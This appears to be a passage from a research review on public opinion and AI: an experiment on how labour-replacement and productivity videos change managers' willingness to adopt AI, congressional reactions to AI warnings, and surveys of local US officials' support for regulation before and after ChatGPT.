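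The video about replacing labour made managers less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Roughly two-thirds of those who saw it were less willing than the average manager in the control group. It also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. The managers became more cautious about both hiring and AI, even though learning that AI can replace workers might have led them to buy more of it.

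The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most managers already liked AI, so they learned little from good news about it. The video did make some managers more eager to argue for AI, mainly those whose teams used it little or whose executives supported it less.

The labour video had a much larger effect than most AI messages have on policy views. One reason may be that managers who fear automation can act on that fear by postponing a purchase, while voters have to hope that a law will pass and work. The comparison is loose because the managers only stated their intentions, minutes after watching a video that may have made the expected answer apparent.

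Merritt and colleagues did not ask about safety measures, and their videos did not describe progress as gradual or sudden. Their result still matters for AI companies that predict rapid job losses. If such predictions make other firms delay adopting AI while developers keep improving it, the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for will grow. When those firms adopt it, their workers could experience a sudden change even if the technology had improved smoothly.

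### Officials

Members of Congress responded to the warnings before polls could measure the public's reaction. Within about a day of Coxon's resignation, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of racing to build "a death machine". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for other senators on AI's dangers.

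These reactions were all statements rather than votes, and they are weak evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Lieu had already wanted a kill switch, and Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, so the news may only have given them a chance to repeat those views. Senator Ted Cruz's reaction is stronger evidence, because he is a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, yet he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. But VandeHei and Allen point out that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had already rattled Washington, so even Cruz may have been responding to more than the warnings.

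An earlier shock, the release of ChatGPT, had a clearer effect on officials' opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before the release, and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

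With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, so the 18-point rise in support is almost certainly real. The cause is less clear. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release is the obvious candidate, but within a few months it brought a product that officials could try, heavy news coverage and a public argument about extinction, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

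They also expect more jumps in support for regulation, because they think that advances in AI tend to be sudden and significant. The polls from 2026 give some reason for doubt. More people now support regulation, so fewer are left to change their minds after the next advance. Republican and Democratic voters moved in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, but seem to have moved apart in 2026.

The survey also suggests that worry about AI does not mean support for every remedy. Republican and Democratic officials expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. Across the two years, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. More than half also felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, which suggests that a good briefing might influence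 them more than alarming headlines.

Local councillors have less power than senators, and 57% of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Lundgren and Tallberg's data give some indication of what more powerful people think. Participants with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, but supported government authority over AI companies more strongly. Few of these participants were probably legislators, though, and the comparison shows only a correlation.

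The reactions in Congress and the survey of local officials can't show whether framing affected officials' views, because nobody randomly varied what the officials heard. Researchers could test this by sending a randomly chosen half of a group of officials a briefing that describes AI progress as gradual, and the other half one that describes it as sudden. With 500 officials, about as many as Hatz and colleagues reached each year, the difference between the halves would have to be at least about 12 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need about 3,000 officials, so they would probably have to recruit across many states or include legislators' staff.
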